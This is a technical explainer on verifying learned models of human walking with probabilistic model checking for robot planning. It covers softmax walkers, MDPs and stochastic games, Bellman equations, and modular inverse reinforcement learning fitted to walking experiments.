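# Formal Verification of Learned Human Movement Models in Robot Planning

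## Robot planning around people and the basics of probabilistic model checking

A robot crossing a walkway while a person walks along it must choose its next move before it can observe the person's next step. To choose well, it needs a model of how people walk, and engineers now usually fit such models to recorded human behaviour. Formal verification of a learned movement model means converting the model into a mathematical structure with finitely many states and using that structure to compute the probability of certain events, such as a collision or an arrival at the far side within thirty steps. The usual method is probabilistic model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) surveys its use for robots and other autonomous systems. *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, a 2018 conference paper by Junges, Jansen and colleagues,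 applies it to people walking among obstacles and a robot that shares the space with them.

### Prediction and the limits of testing

To stay out of a person's path, a planner has to estimate where that person will be a few seconds from now. Simply stopping the robot when something gets in its way protects people it would otherwise hit, but does much less for people who run into it. *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고* (이, 2026), a report for the Korean daily Seoul Shinmun, describes a crash in Jersey City in October 2025. A cyclist says that a delivery robot suddenly cut in front of him and that he went over his handlebars, suffering a concussion and a broken collarbone. The website of the robot's maker, Avride, describes ultrasonic sensors that halt the robot at once when an unexpected object appears on its route. If the cyclist's account is accurate, those sensors didn't address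 the danger, because the robot had entered his route. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) describes a similar dispute now before the courts, in which a woman alleges that a Starship Technologies robot knocked her to the ground in a parking garage in 2023.

Developers could rehearse crossings with real people and count the collisions, but Junges and colleagues object that repeated physical experiments are costly and may put the participants at risk. It also takes many crossings to show that collisions are rare. A robot with a true collision probability of 0.3% per crossing would still complete 1,000 crossings without a collision about 5% of the time, so 1,000 collision-free crossings support an upper bound of only about 0.3% at 95% confidence. A bound of one in a million takes about three million collision-free crossings, and the count arguably starts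 again whenever the developers change the software.

Fleet mileage has the same problem. After one of its robots shattered a bus shelter in Chicago, Coco Robotics said that this was its first collision with such a structure in more than a million miles of deliveries, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. If collisions occur independently and at a constant rate, one in a million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate between about one per 40 million miles and one per 180,000 miles, and that range covers only collisions with a stationary object.

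Simulation removes the danger to participants, but it still requires a model of pedestrians, and random runs are a poor way to find rare events. If a collision has a one-in-a-million probability per run, there is about a 37% chance that a million runs will contain no collision. Junges and colleagues note that their own model of walking contains rather small probabilities, so a simulation study would need special rare-event methods. They add that a simulator has no obvious way to handle human behaviour whose probability the model leaves unspecified. Probabilistic model checking avoids both problems by calculating over all of the model's possible runs at once.

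### From scores to probabilities

The learned models at issue come mostly from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent discovers by trial and error which actions bring reward. The central quantity is the Q-value, the expected long-run reward of an action in a state. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less,

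$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big],$$

where the agent follows a fixed way of acting after the first action. A Q-table lists these values for every state and action.

An agent that only wants reward takes the action with the highest Q-value every time. People are less regular, and a useful model of them has to give the second-best movement some chance of happening. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, the preprint that preceded the conference paper, treat table entries as scores for a walker's possible movements, where a higher score makes a movement more likely. The softmax function converts scores to probabilities. If the movements have scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$, movement $i$ receives the probability

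$$p_i=\frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{x_j/\tau}}.$$

The number $\tau>0$ is the temperature, and it sets how random the behaviour is.

In the preprint's running example, an obstacle is a little over two grid cells away, ahead and to the right. The avoidance table gives a score of 0 for a step to the left, −0.67 for a step straight on and −0.32 for a step to the right. If only these scores are used, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.45, 0.23 and 0.32. At 0.1, the probabilities are 0.960, 0.001 and 0.039, so the walker nearly always goes left. At 10, all three lie between 0.32 and 0.35, so the obstacle has little effect on the walker's choice.

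The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, since $p_i/p_j=e^{(x_i-x_j)/\tau}$, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Softmax never gives a movement with a finite score a probability of exactly zero. To exclude an impossible movement, such as a step off the edge of the map, the modeller sets its score to minus infinity. If the walker can step into the robot's cell at all, the model contains a run in which that happens. For verification, it is therefore more useful to ask how probable a collision is than whether one is possible.

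### Markov chains, decision processes and games

A Markov chain consists of a set of states and, for each state, one probability distribution over the next state. The next state depends only on the current one. A softmax walker whose scores are fixed in each situation is a Markov chain. Its state consists of the person's position, the direction they are facing and the objects still present, and softmax gives the distribution over the next state.

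A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds choices. It consists of a finite set of states $S$, an initial state $s_I$, a finite set of actions $Act$ and a transition function $P(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The actions available in state $s$ form a subset $Act(s)$ of $Act$, and for each of them the probabilities over next states add up to 1. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell the robot can go east or southeast. If it chooses east, it moves there with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. The MDP doesn't specify how likely the robot is to choose east or southeast.

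That missing information is nondeterminism, a choice to which the model assigns no probability. Rolling a loaded die is random, and an analyst who knows the bias can average over the outcomes. If the analyst knows only that somebody will set the die down on one of its faces, the outcome is nondeterministic, and the analyst has to consider each face in turn because there are no probabilities to average with.

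In a model of a robot among people, nondeterminism has two sources. One is the robot's choices, which the planner is free to make and which Junges and colleagues call controllable. The other is the person's choices, which they call uncontrollable and which remain in the model where the data don't fully determine the person's behavior. For example, if a model scores movements by the nearest obstacle and two obstacles are equally close, it doesn't determine which one the person is steering around.

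Leaving the choice open produces a range, whose width measures how much the gap in the data matters. Filling the gap with a guess, such as even odds for the two obstacles, simplifies the calculation and gives a single number, but that number mixes data with an assumption that no observation supports, and the result doesn't show how much each contributes. The range can be pessimistic. Its low end may belong to a pedestrian who resolves every ambiguity, at every step, in the way that suits the robot least, and possibly no real person behaves like that. This pessimism is tolerable, often even welcome, in a safety bound, but it can be badly misleading in a forecast of what a typical pedestrian will do.

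A strategy is a rule that settles the open choices. In general, it may depend on the whole history of the run and may be random. Fixing a strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which every event has a definite probability. Strategies that pick one fixed action per state are enough to achieve the highest and lowest probabilities of ever reaching some set of states, so *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) considers only these. A finite MDP has finitely many such strategies, although usually far too many to try one by one.

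A two-player stochastic game is an MDP whose states are divided between two players. The player who owns a state chooses the action there, and chance then determines the next state as before. Here one player is the robot, and the other stands for whatever the learned model leaves unspecified about the person. This second player has no aims of its own, but treating it as an opponent ensures that the robot's guarantee holds whatever it chooses. The same formalism also covers situations with two real decision makers. Parker (2024) gives shared human–robot control as an example in *PRISM-games*, a talk about the software tool of that name.

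### Properties in words and symbols

A model checker takes two inputs, a model and a property in a formal notation. Three kinds of property carry most of the weight in robot planning:

- *Eventually reach $T$*, written $\lozenge T$, where $T$ is a set of target states. A run satisfies it if the run enters $T$ at any point.
- *Reach $T$ within $k$ steps*, written $\lozenge^{\le k}T$.
- *Reach the goal while avoiding a crash*, written $\neg\mathit{crash}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{goal}$. The letter U is read "until": no crash occurs until the run has reached the goal.

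Adding a probability bound to a property of runs gives a requirement on the model. For example, $\mathbb{P}_{\le 0.01}(\lozenge\,\mathit{crash})$ means that the probability of ever crashing is at most 1%. In a game, the formula also specifies which player must guarantee the bound. Parker's example $\langle\langle r_1\rangle\rangle\,\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.99}[\neg\mathit{hazard}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{goal}_1]$ means that robot 1 has a strategy that, whatever the other player does, gives it a probability of at least 0.99 of reaching its goal without entering a hazard first.

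The choice among these properties matters in practice. A robot that stays parked away from the walkway meets a requirement only to avoid crashes, but it fails the "until" property because it never reaches its goal. Unbounded reachability counts a person who wanders in circles for 500 steps before arriving as a success, and a suitable step bound excludes such cases.

All three properties reduce to computing the probability of reaching certain states. The checker handles "reach the goal while avoiding a crash" by changing the model so that no run can leave a crash state, then computing the probability of reaching the goal. For pure safety, the probability of never crashing is 1 minus the probability of eventually crashing, so the worst case is 1 minus the maximum crash probability.

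### The Bellman equations

Reachability probabilities satisfy a simple consistency condition. From a state in $T$, the probability of reaching $T$ is 1. From any other state, it is the average of the probabilities at the next states, weighted by how likely each of them is. In an MDP that average depends on the action, so the maximum probability takes the best action and the minimum takes the worst:

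$$x^{\max}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & s\in T\\[2pt] \displaystyle\max_{a\in Act(s)}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x^{\max}(s') & s\notin T\end{cases}$$

$$x^{\min}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & s\in T\\[2pt] \displaystyle\min_{a\in Act(s)}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x^{\min}(s') & s\notin T\end{cases}$$

These are the Bellman equations for reachability, and they can have several solutions. For example, a dead-end state that leads only to itself has the equation $x=x$, which any number satisfies. Chatterjee and colleagues note that setting every state to 1 always solves the system, and that the true probabilities are the least solution. The least solution assigns 0 to the dead end, which is correct because the target can't be reached from there.

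Value iteration approaches that solution from below. It starts with the value 1 for target states and 0 for all others, substitutes these values into the right-hand side, takes the results as the new values, and repeats. After $k$ rounds, the value at $s$ is the best (or worst) probability of reaching $T$ within $k$ steps, so the same procedure can be used for step-bounded questions.

A tiny example shows the mechanics. In state $s$ there are two actions. Action $a$ reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and fails for good with probability 0.1. Action $b$ reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and otherwise returns to $s$ for another try. With the goal worth 1 and failure worth 0, each round of value iteration computes

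$$x_{k+1}=\max\{0.9,\ 0.6+0.4\,x_k\}\quad\text{or}\quad x_{k+1}=\min\{0.9,\ 0.6+0.4\,x_k\},$$

starting from $x_0=0$.

| Steps allowed | Minimum probability of reaching the goal | Maximum probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.984 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9936 |
| No limit | 0.9 | 1 |

The minimum settles at 0.9 after three rounds. The maximum approaches 1 without reaching it, closing 60% of the remaining gap in each round. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger, 2024) points out that plain value iteration does not show how large the remaining gap is.

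With unlimited time, the best strategy is always to take $b$, which eventually succeeds with probability 1, and the worst is always to take $a$. With one step left, the ranking reverses because $a$ succeeds with probability 0.9 and $b$ with only 0.6. The best strategy for two steps is therefore to take $b$ first and then take $a$ if the run is back in $s$, which succeeds with probability $0.6+0.4\times0.9=0.96$. A fixed action per state is enough for unbounded reachability, but with a deadline the best action can depend on how many steps remain.

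If an analyst guessed that $a$ and $b$ were equally likely on every visit to $s$, the probability would solve $x=0.5\times0.9+0.5\,(0.6+0.4x)$, which gives 0.9375. The model does not support such a precise figure, because it implies only that the probability is between 0.9 and 1.

In a game both operators appear in the same system. Let $S_R$ be the states where the robot chooses and $S_H$ the states where the unresolved part of the person's behaviour does. The value of the game for a robot that wants to reach $T$ is the least solution of

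$$V(s)=\begin{cases}1 & s\in T\\[2pt] \displaystyle\max_{a\in Act(s)}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s') & s\in S_R\setminus T\\[6pt] \displaystyle\min_{a\in Act(s)}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s') & s\in S_H\setminus T\end{cases}$$

When $T$ is something bad, such as a crash, the robot minimises and the other player maximises. Azeem and colleagues recall a classical result that this value is well defined because it doesn't depend on which player commits to a strategy first. When the robot maximises, the maximum over its strategies of the worst case equals the minimum over the opponent's strategies of the robot's best reply.

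The small example extends to a game with one more state, $r$, where the robot can wait or go. Waiting leads to the goal with probability 0.93 and to failure otherwise, while going leads to $s$, where the person chooses. Then $V(s)=0.9$, so waiting is better and guarantees a 0.93 probability of reaching the goal. A planner that assumed a cooperative person would value $s$ at 1 and go. A planner that used the even-odds guess would also go, because it would value $s$ at 0.9375. In both cases the robot's worst-case probability would be 0.9, although it could have guaranteed 0.93.

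### What a check establishes

Kwiatkowska and colleagues define an MDP as satisfying a probability bound if the bound holds under every strategy, meaning every way of resolving the model's nondeterminism. A lower bound therefore holds if the minimum probability satisfies it. In the example, the minimum is 0.9, so the requirement $\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.9}(\lozenge\,\mathit{goal})$ holds and $\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.95}(\lozenge\,\mathit{goal})$ fails. The strategy that takes $a$ is a witness to the failure, and an engineer can inspect it to see which unresolved choice causes the violation. An upper bound, such as a cap on the crash probability, holds if the maximum probability satisfies it.

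When the robot makes the choices, the question is whether some strategy meets the requirement. This problem is called strategy synthesis. If the robot controls $s$, it can achieve even $\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1}(\lozenge\,\mathit{goal})$ by always taking $b$. In a game, the checker searches for one robot strategy that meets the requirement against every strategy of the other player. Junges and colleagues describe the outcome as either a strategy that provably meets the specification or a report that no such strategy exists.

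A probabilistic model checking result covers every run of the model, including rare ones that testing would probably miss. It has no sampling uncertainty, though the computation can introduce numerical error. However, if the learned scores imply a 0.1% chance of a sudden left turn and real pedestrians make one 2% of the time, the computed probability will be correct for the model but not necessarily for real pedestrians.

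## How walking data become movement scores

Researchers infer movement scores, such as those in the earlier avoidance table, from recorded walks because they cannot observe the scores directly. They must first restrict the table's form, since a table covering every possible scene would be far too large for any recording to fill.

### One table per task

Rothkopf and Ballard (2010), in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, describe a simulated walker, or avatar, with three tasks: staying on a sidewalk, picking up litter and avoiding obstacles. A single Q-table for all three would need a row for every combination of the walker's position relative to the sidewalk, the litter and the obstacle. Modular reinforcement learning replaces it with three small tables. Each task, or module, is an MDP with its own states, transitions and rewards, and the modules share one set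 of movements because the walker has only one body. The score of a movement $a$ is the sum of its values in the separate tables:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}Q^{(n)}(s^{(n)},a).$$

Here $s^{(n)}$ is the part of the scene that matters for module $n$, such as the distance and direction of an obstacle.

Giving each module its own table takes far fewer entries than using one joint table. Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, use three modules of 121 states each, or 363 states altogether, whereas a joint table would need $121^3$, which is more than 1.7 million. With five movements per state, the three tables have 1,815 entries in total, and the joint table would have more than eight million. A fourth task of the same size would add 121 states to the modular version but multiply the number of states in the joint version by 121.

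Some evidence suggests that people divide the work in a similar way. Rothkopf and Ballard's 2010 paper recounts an experiment in which litter and obstacles differed only in colour. People looked at the centre of an object when they were going to pick it up, and at its edges when they were going to avoid it.

Adding the tables is correct only if the tasks don't interfere with each other. An obstacle must not change how a step brings the walker closer to the litter, and the reward for litter must not depend on obstacles. Rothkopf and Ballard argue that navigation meets both conditions. The sum can still be wrong, though, because the tasks share one body. If each table gives the values for a walker who will pursue only that task from the next step on, adding them counts rewards from futures that can't all happen.

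Suppose one piece of litter lies three steps to the left and another three steps to the right, each is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.8. A step to the left leaves the pieces two and four steps away, so its score is $0.8^2+0.8^4=0.64+0.41=1.05$. But a walker who fetches the left piece first reaches the right one after eight more steps, and so can obtain at most $0.8^2+0.8^8=0.81$. The total is therefore better understood as a score than as an expected reward, though it could still describe people, who may well overcount in the same way.

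### From recorded steps to weights

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and works out behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and works out which rewards would explain it. In general this is a badly underdetermined problem, so Rothkopf and Ballard (2013) fix most of the answer in advance. They assume that they know where rewards occur: at a target, on the walkway and wherever the walker is clear of obstacles. What remains unknown is how much each task matters. Multiplying all the rewards in a module by a constant multiplies its Q-values by the same constant, so they solve each task once for a reward of 1, call the result $Q_1^{(n)}$, and write

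$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}w^{(n)}\,Q_1^{(n)}(s^{(n)},a).$$

For three tasks, only the three weights $w^{(n)}$ have to come from data.

Softmax connects the weights to the recordings. If the walker was in state $s_t$ at time $t$ and made movement $a_t$, the model gives the whole record of $T$ movements the probability

$$L=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{e^{\eta Q(s_t,a_t)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\eta Q(s_t,b)}},$$

where $b$ runs over all available movements and $\eta=1/\tau$ is the inverse of the temperature. This is the likelihood, and the best weights are those that make it as large as possible. If people in the recordings often leave the path to get around obstacles, for instance, a larger obstacle weight makes those movements more probable and raises $L$.

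The weights must also sum to one. Rothkopf and Ballard require this because the likelihood could otherwise keep rising as the weights grow. That is true for a walker who always makes the highest-scoring movement, because larger weights push the probability of that movement ever closer to 1. More generally, the restriction is needed because only the product $\eta w^{(n)}$ enters the formula. Doubling every weight and halving $\eta$ gives the same result, so the two settings fit any data equally well. Once the weights sum to one, each is a task's share of the total.

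If the modeller fixes $\eta$ beforehand and requires the weights to sum to one, the data determine the walker's priorities but not how consistently the walker acts on them. The priorities may be enough for a psychologist, but model checking requires the probabilities, which depend on $\eta$ as much as on the weights.

The 2013 derivation also contains an algebraic error. It replaces the softmax of the summed scores with a product of separate softmaxes, one per module, and the two are not equal. If two modules both score a step left at 1 and a step right at 0, with $\eta=1$, the summed scores are 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The product of separate softmaxes gives 0.53 and 0.07, which don't add up to 1. The 2018 version of the method uses the correct denominator.

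The slip seems to have done limited harm, at least in simulation. Rothkopf and Ballard chose a set of weights, had an avatar learn to walk with them, recorded its movements and estimated the weights from the recording. They did this 100 times for each combination of weights on a grid with a spacing of 0.1. With a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, the root-mean-square error stayed below 0.15 for almost all combinations. That error is small enough to identify a dominant task, but large for a weight of 0.2. The estimates became clearly worse when the walkway had fewer than about 20 objects, because the avatar then met too few of them.

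The simulations also showed why an average path is a poor summary of how somebody walks. An avatar rewarded only for avoiding obstacles drifted to different corners on different runs, even with the same weights. Averaging those runs would give a route that the avatar rarely took.

All of this tests the estimation method under ideal conditions, because the same kind of model, with the same states and modules, both generated the data and was fitted to them. Testing whether people walk as the model describes requires recordings of people.

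### Twenty-five people in a virtual room

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, supplied them. Their subjects were 25 undergraduates who wore a virtual reality headset and motion trackers and physically walked through a virtual room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres. The room contained 12 targets (blue spheres), 12 obstacles (red cubes) and a curved grey path to a goal. An object vanished when the subject touched it. Each subject walked under four instructions:

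1. Follow the path.
2. Follow the path and avoid the obstacles.
3. Follow the path and collect the targets.
4. Do all three.

Each subject completed four trials per instruction, each with a new path and a new arrangement of objects, for a total of 400 walks. No money was at stake. A fanfare played when a subject hit a relevant target, a buzzer when they hit a relevant obstacle, and a soft pop when they hit anything irrelevant. All subjects received the instructions in the same order, so practice could explain some of the differences between tasks. However, varying the order had no obvious effect in an earlier experiment in the same environment.

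Zhang and colleagues also changed the model. In place of a table, each object contributes

$$Q^{(n)}(s,a)=r^{(n)}\big(\gamma^{(n)}\big)^{d(s,a)},$$

where $d(s,a)$ is the walker's distance from the object after movement $a$. The formula follows from the definition of a Q-value if the walker heads straight for the object and receives the reward $r$ on arrival. The reward is then $d$ steps away, and each step multiplies its present value by $\gamma$. For an obstacle, $r$ is negative. The reward determines how much the object matters and the discount factor determines how far away it still matters, and the data now determine both.

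The 2013 model uses only the nearest object of each type, while the 2018 model adds up the contributions of all of them. The sum always gives a single score, whereas a nearest-object model is ambiguous when two obstacles are equally close.

To fit the model, Zhang and colleagues divided the floor into cells of 0.572 metres, about the length of a step taken while wearing the headset, and the possible headings into 16 directions of 22.5 degrees. They turned the path into a series of waypoints that disappear once the walker reaches them. When the discount factors are fixed, the best rewards are easy to find because every local optimum is also a global one, so they tried a grid of discount factors and solved for the rewards at each point.

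They fitted the values separately for each person and each instruction, using three of the four trials, and tested them on the fourth, rotating until every trial had served as the test. Each trial yields only about 100 recorded movements, so each fit uses roughly 300. Because the layout changed with every trial, the test measures whether the values carry over to an unfamiliar room. Verification depends on this carryover because engineers want to check scenes that nobody has recorded.

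For the combined task, the average rewards, scaled so that their absolute values add up to one, were −0.42 for obstacles, 0.40 for the path and 0.18 for targets. The discount factors were 0.68, 0.94 and 0.77, respectively. If the model counts distance in cells, an obstacle's influence halves about every metre, a target's about every 1.5 metres and a waypoint's about every six metres. Obstacles therefore influence movement strongly but only at close range, while the path influences it across most of the room.

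Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the modules are separable. They took the obstacle values from the second instruction and the target values from the third, averaged the path values of both, and compared the result with the values fitted to the combined task. The average rewards agreed to within 0.01, well inside the standard errors. This is good evidence for adding modules together, but only for tasks the subjects had been told to do. The values of irrelevant objects varied across instructions, and subjects still steered around obstacles to some extent without being told to.

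### How accurate the scores are

The main accuracy test took the states a person had visited and measured the angle between the direction each model scored highest and the direction the person took. The average errors, in degrees, were as follows.

| Model | Path | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full modular model | 17.94 | 27.39 | 26.98 | 27.65 |
| Rewards fixed at +1, −1 or 0, discount factors learned | 17.66 | 27.66 | 29.97 | 29.80 |
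| Discount factor fixed at 0.99, rewards learned | 18.19 | 27.63 | 28.61 | 31.63 |
| Discount factor fixed at 0.5, rewards learned | 21.46 | 36.04 | 34.20 | 39.14 |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 53.87 | 53.37 | 59.86 | 51.09 |

Random guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees. The full model's error on the combined task is 27.65 degrees, a little more than the width of one of its 22.5-degree direction bins. Over a single step of 0.572 metres, an error of that size misplaces the person by about 27 centimetres.

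Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method in the comparison, infers a probability distribution over possible rewards without dividing the task into modules. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results to its large, undivided state space and the small amount of data. The 23-degree gap therefore reflects the benefit of modularity with a few hundred recorded movements, and it could shrink with more data.

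Most of the gain comes from the division into modules rather than from the fitted rewards. With rewards set to +1, −1 or 0 according to the instruction, the error on the combined task is 29.80 degrees, only about two degrees worse than the full model's. On the path-only task, this simpler version has a slightly lower error than the full model, but the difference is less than the standard error.

A second test let the models walk through the whole room and counted the targets and obstacles they touched. The full model came closest to the human counts overall. The counts from the version with a discount factor of 0.99 didn't match the instructions, even though its angular error was within two degrees of the full model's on three of the four tasks. A model can evidently get individual steps nearly right and still get whole walks wrong. Reachability is a property of whole walks, so the object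 counts are more relevant to verification than the angular error.

Neither measure tests the softmax probabilities, because in both comparisons the full model always made its highest-scoring movement. A model could therefore do well on both measures and still misjudge how often people make a rare movement, such as a sudden sidestep. Zhang and colleagues did use softmax to generate sets of simulated walks, which matched the recorded walks well, but they judged the match by eye.

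Zhang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1 by default, so in their fits the overall size of the rewards determines how random the walker is. The published rewards are averages scaled to sum to one, which discards that information. Anyone who builds a walker from these averages has to choose a temperature again.

The averages also hide large differences between people. Some subjects took drastically different routes in the same room under the same instruction, and a statistical test on the fitted rewards showed clear individual differences. For the obstacle reward in the combined task, the reported standard error of 0.029 across 25 people implies a standard deviation of about 0.15, roughly a third of the average. Part of that spread must be estimation noise, because each fit uses so little data. Even so, when a robot meets a stranger, that person's reward values are unknown, and softmax randomness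 fitted to one individual doesn't cover this uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues list further limits of the model. They chose the states and the three modules by hand. Addition is also only one way to combine modules, and people might instead attend to one task at a time. The room contained only stationary objects, so the fitted scores don't measure how people react to a moving robot.

### Randomness in the future as well as the present

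Using softmax with the 2013 Q-values is inconsistent. The Q-values are calculated as if the walker will make the best choice at every later step, but softmax gives the walker some chance of choosing differently at each of those steps. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) removes this inconsistency by assigning probabilities to entire sequences of decisions instead of single movements. When each movement has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to $e$ raised to its total reward. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path with a lower reward is less likely but never impossible.

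*Forecasting Interactive Dynamics of Pedestrians with Fictitious Play* (2016) gives the equations that follow for pedestrians. Let $f(x)$ be a list of measured properties of location $x$, and let $\theta$ be the learned weights for those properties. Then

$$Q(x,a)=\theta^{\top}f(x)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\big],\qquad V(x)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(x,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid x)=e^{Q(x,a)-V(x)}.$$

The last expression, the probability of movement $a$ at $x$, is an ordinary softmax with a temperature of 1. The usual Bellman equation computes $V$ with a maximum over movements. Here a smoothed maximum replaces it, so every available movement contributes to $V$. The learning procedure adjusts $\theta$ until the model's walks accumulate the same properties, on average, as the recorded walks.

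Replacing the usual maximum with the smoothed one changes the predictions. In a small example, a walker can turn left into a corridor with one route to the exit, or right towards a fork with two routes. All three routes have a total reward of −2. The usual maximum gives both turns the value −2, so softmax gives each turn a probability of 1/2. The smoothed maximum at the fork is $\log(2e^{-2})=-2+\log 2$, about −1.31, so softmax gives the right turn a probability of 2/3, and each of the three routes has a probability of 1/3. A robot waiting in the left corridor would therefore meet the walker half the time under the first model and a third of the time under the second, although both use the same rewards. Data on real choices are needed to determine which model is more accurate.

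Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues applied the method to robot navigation in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (2009), which the survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) describes as influential. They assume that people move efficiently towards a destination, and they learn a cost function of the surroundings from past walks. The learned costs carry over to rearranged rooms and entirely new ones, and the robot can use the predictions to balance its travel time against disruption to pedestrians.

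The maximum-entropy model captures detours that make sense only in view of a distant goal, but somebody has to supply or infer that goal and solve the equations again whenever the goal or the layout changes. The 2018 modular formula needs only the distances to nearby objects and a few fitted numbers. For a given scene and goal, both produce one probability distribution over movements in each state, so a model checker can treat either as a Markov chain.

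Neither of these models covers people who respond to one another. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) extends the maximum-entropy method to several people at once and tests it on recordings from a busy intersection on a university campus. The extended method predicted their paths more accurately than the single-person version and needed only a few training examples. It uses an approximation to make the calculation feasible, which loses some accuracy, and nobody has yet derived an exact bound on the loss. Without an exact bound, the error may be acceptable in a forecast, but it is awkward in a verification result because it would carry over into the computed probability.

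### Walkers with imperfect information

All these forms of inverse reinforcement learning model a person who knows exactly where everything is. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, argue that this leaves out an essential part of walking. People see distant objects imprecisely, remember positions imperfectly and sometimes look around to find out more. They also plan ahead, and their routes on rugged ground reflect plans at least five steps long.

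Rothkopf and Hayhoe favour partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, in which the person never sees the true state and acts on a belief, a probability distribution over possible states. One such model simulates people who walk two sides of a triangle and then return to their starting point. With one set of parameters, it reproduced the routes and errors from three earlier studies, each from a different laboratory. Newer inverse methods can also use behaviour to estimate a person's perceptual uncertainty, movement variability and mistaken beliefs.

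As of October 2025, however, nobody had applied these methods to extended natural tasks, and Rothkopf and Hayhoe consider it an open question whether they scale that far. The methods would also make model checking harder. A modular walker's state is a position and a heading among known objects, and the possible states fit into a finite list. If a walker acts on beliefs, the state must also include those beliefs, and even two possible positions for one obstacle allow infinitely many beliefs about where it is.

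## How movement scores become a Markov decision process

Once the floor is a grid, a modular walker can be in only finitely many situations, so a program can list them all and work out what happens next in each. Junges and colleagues wrote such a program. It takes a map of the scene, a Q-table for each movement and task, the weights of the tasks and a temperature. It outputs a behaviour MDP that describes one modelled person in that scene. The tables and weights come from the 2013 method of Rothkopf and Ballard, in which only the nearest object of each type affects the walker. The tables refer to distances and angles instead of fixed places, so they still apply when an obstacle moves, but the program must then build a new MDP.

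### The grid, the person and the objects

The scene is a rectangular grid of cells, and its features are obstacles, pieces of litter and waypoints that mark the path. The running example has five columns and five rows, numbered from 0 to 4, with $y$ increasing to the north. Four waypoints, $f_1$ to $f_4$, run up the middle column from (2,1) to (2,4). The obstacles are $f_5$ at (3,3), $f_6$ at (0,2) and $f_7$ at (0,4), and the litter is $f_8$ at (1,3) and $f_9$ at (4,3).

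The person occupies one cell and faces in one of eight directions, 45 degrees apart. At each step they go left, straight or right. A left or right movement turns them by 45 degrees, and every movement takes them one cell in the direction they then face. If $\ell$ is the current cell, $\alpha$ the current heading and $\beta$ the turn, the new position is

$$\big(\ell+\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha+\beta),\ (\alpha+\beta)\bmod 2\pi\big),$$

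where $\mathrm{Dir}$ converts a heading into a step on the grid, such as (0,1) for north and (−1,1) for northwest. A person at (2,1) who faces north can therefore reach (1,2), (2,2) or (3,2).

The text of the 2018 paper puts the step before the turn, but the formula and the preprint's example put the turn first, so the calculations below do too. The order matters for a robot because, if the step came first, all three movements would take the person to (2,2), and a robot at (1,2) would see them turn before they could enter its cell.

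The three movements leave out some ordinary behaviour. The modelled person can't stop, so the MDP doesn't include people pausing to let a robot pass. They also can't turn on the spot, so reversing direction takes four steps and leaves them three cells to one side of where they began. A diagonal step counts as one step, although it is about 41% longer than a straight one.

When the person enters a feature's cell, the feature disappears permanently, because they have collected the litter, passed the waypoint or run over the obstacle. People therefore tend to avoid obstacles but aren't physically blocked by them. This rule matches the virtual-reality experiment, where objects vanished on contact, but it poorly describes fixed obstacles such as lamp posts.

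A state consists of a cell, a heading and a set of remaining features, because the person's next movement depends on which features remain. The running example has at most $25\times 8\times 2^9=102{,}400$ states, many of them unreachable.

Recording the features also makes some properties easy to express. For example, "the person never walks into $f_5$" means that $f_5$ remains in every state of the run. To measure how well the modelled person performs a task, Junges and colleagues give a reward of 1 to every transition that removes a feature of the relevant type. The expected total reward for obstacles is then the average number of obstacles the person hits.

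### From a situation to a distribution

For each state, the program carries out the following steps:

1. For each task, find the nearest remaining feature of the matching type by straight-line distance.
2. Measure the distance to that feature and the angle between the person's heading and the direction of the feature.
3. Look up the scores for left, straight and right in the task's Q-tables.
4. Multiply each task's three scores by the task's weight, and add the results movement by movement.
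5. Replace the score of any movement that leaves the grid with minus infinity.
6. Apply softmax at the chosen temperature.
7. Give each movement's successor state the resulting probability.

The lookup is coarse. In the published fragment of the avoidance tables, one row covers obstacles between 15 and 45 degrees to the right, and one column covers distances between two and three cells. Every obstacle within those limits produces the same three scores.

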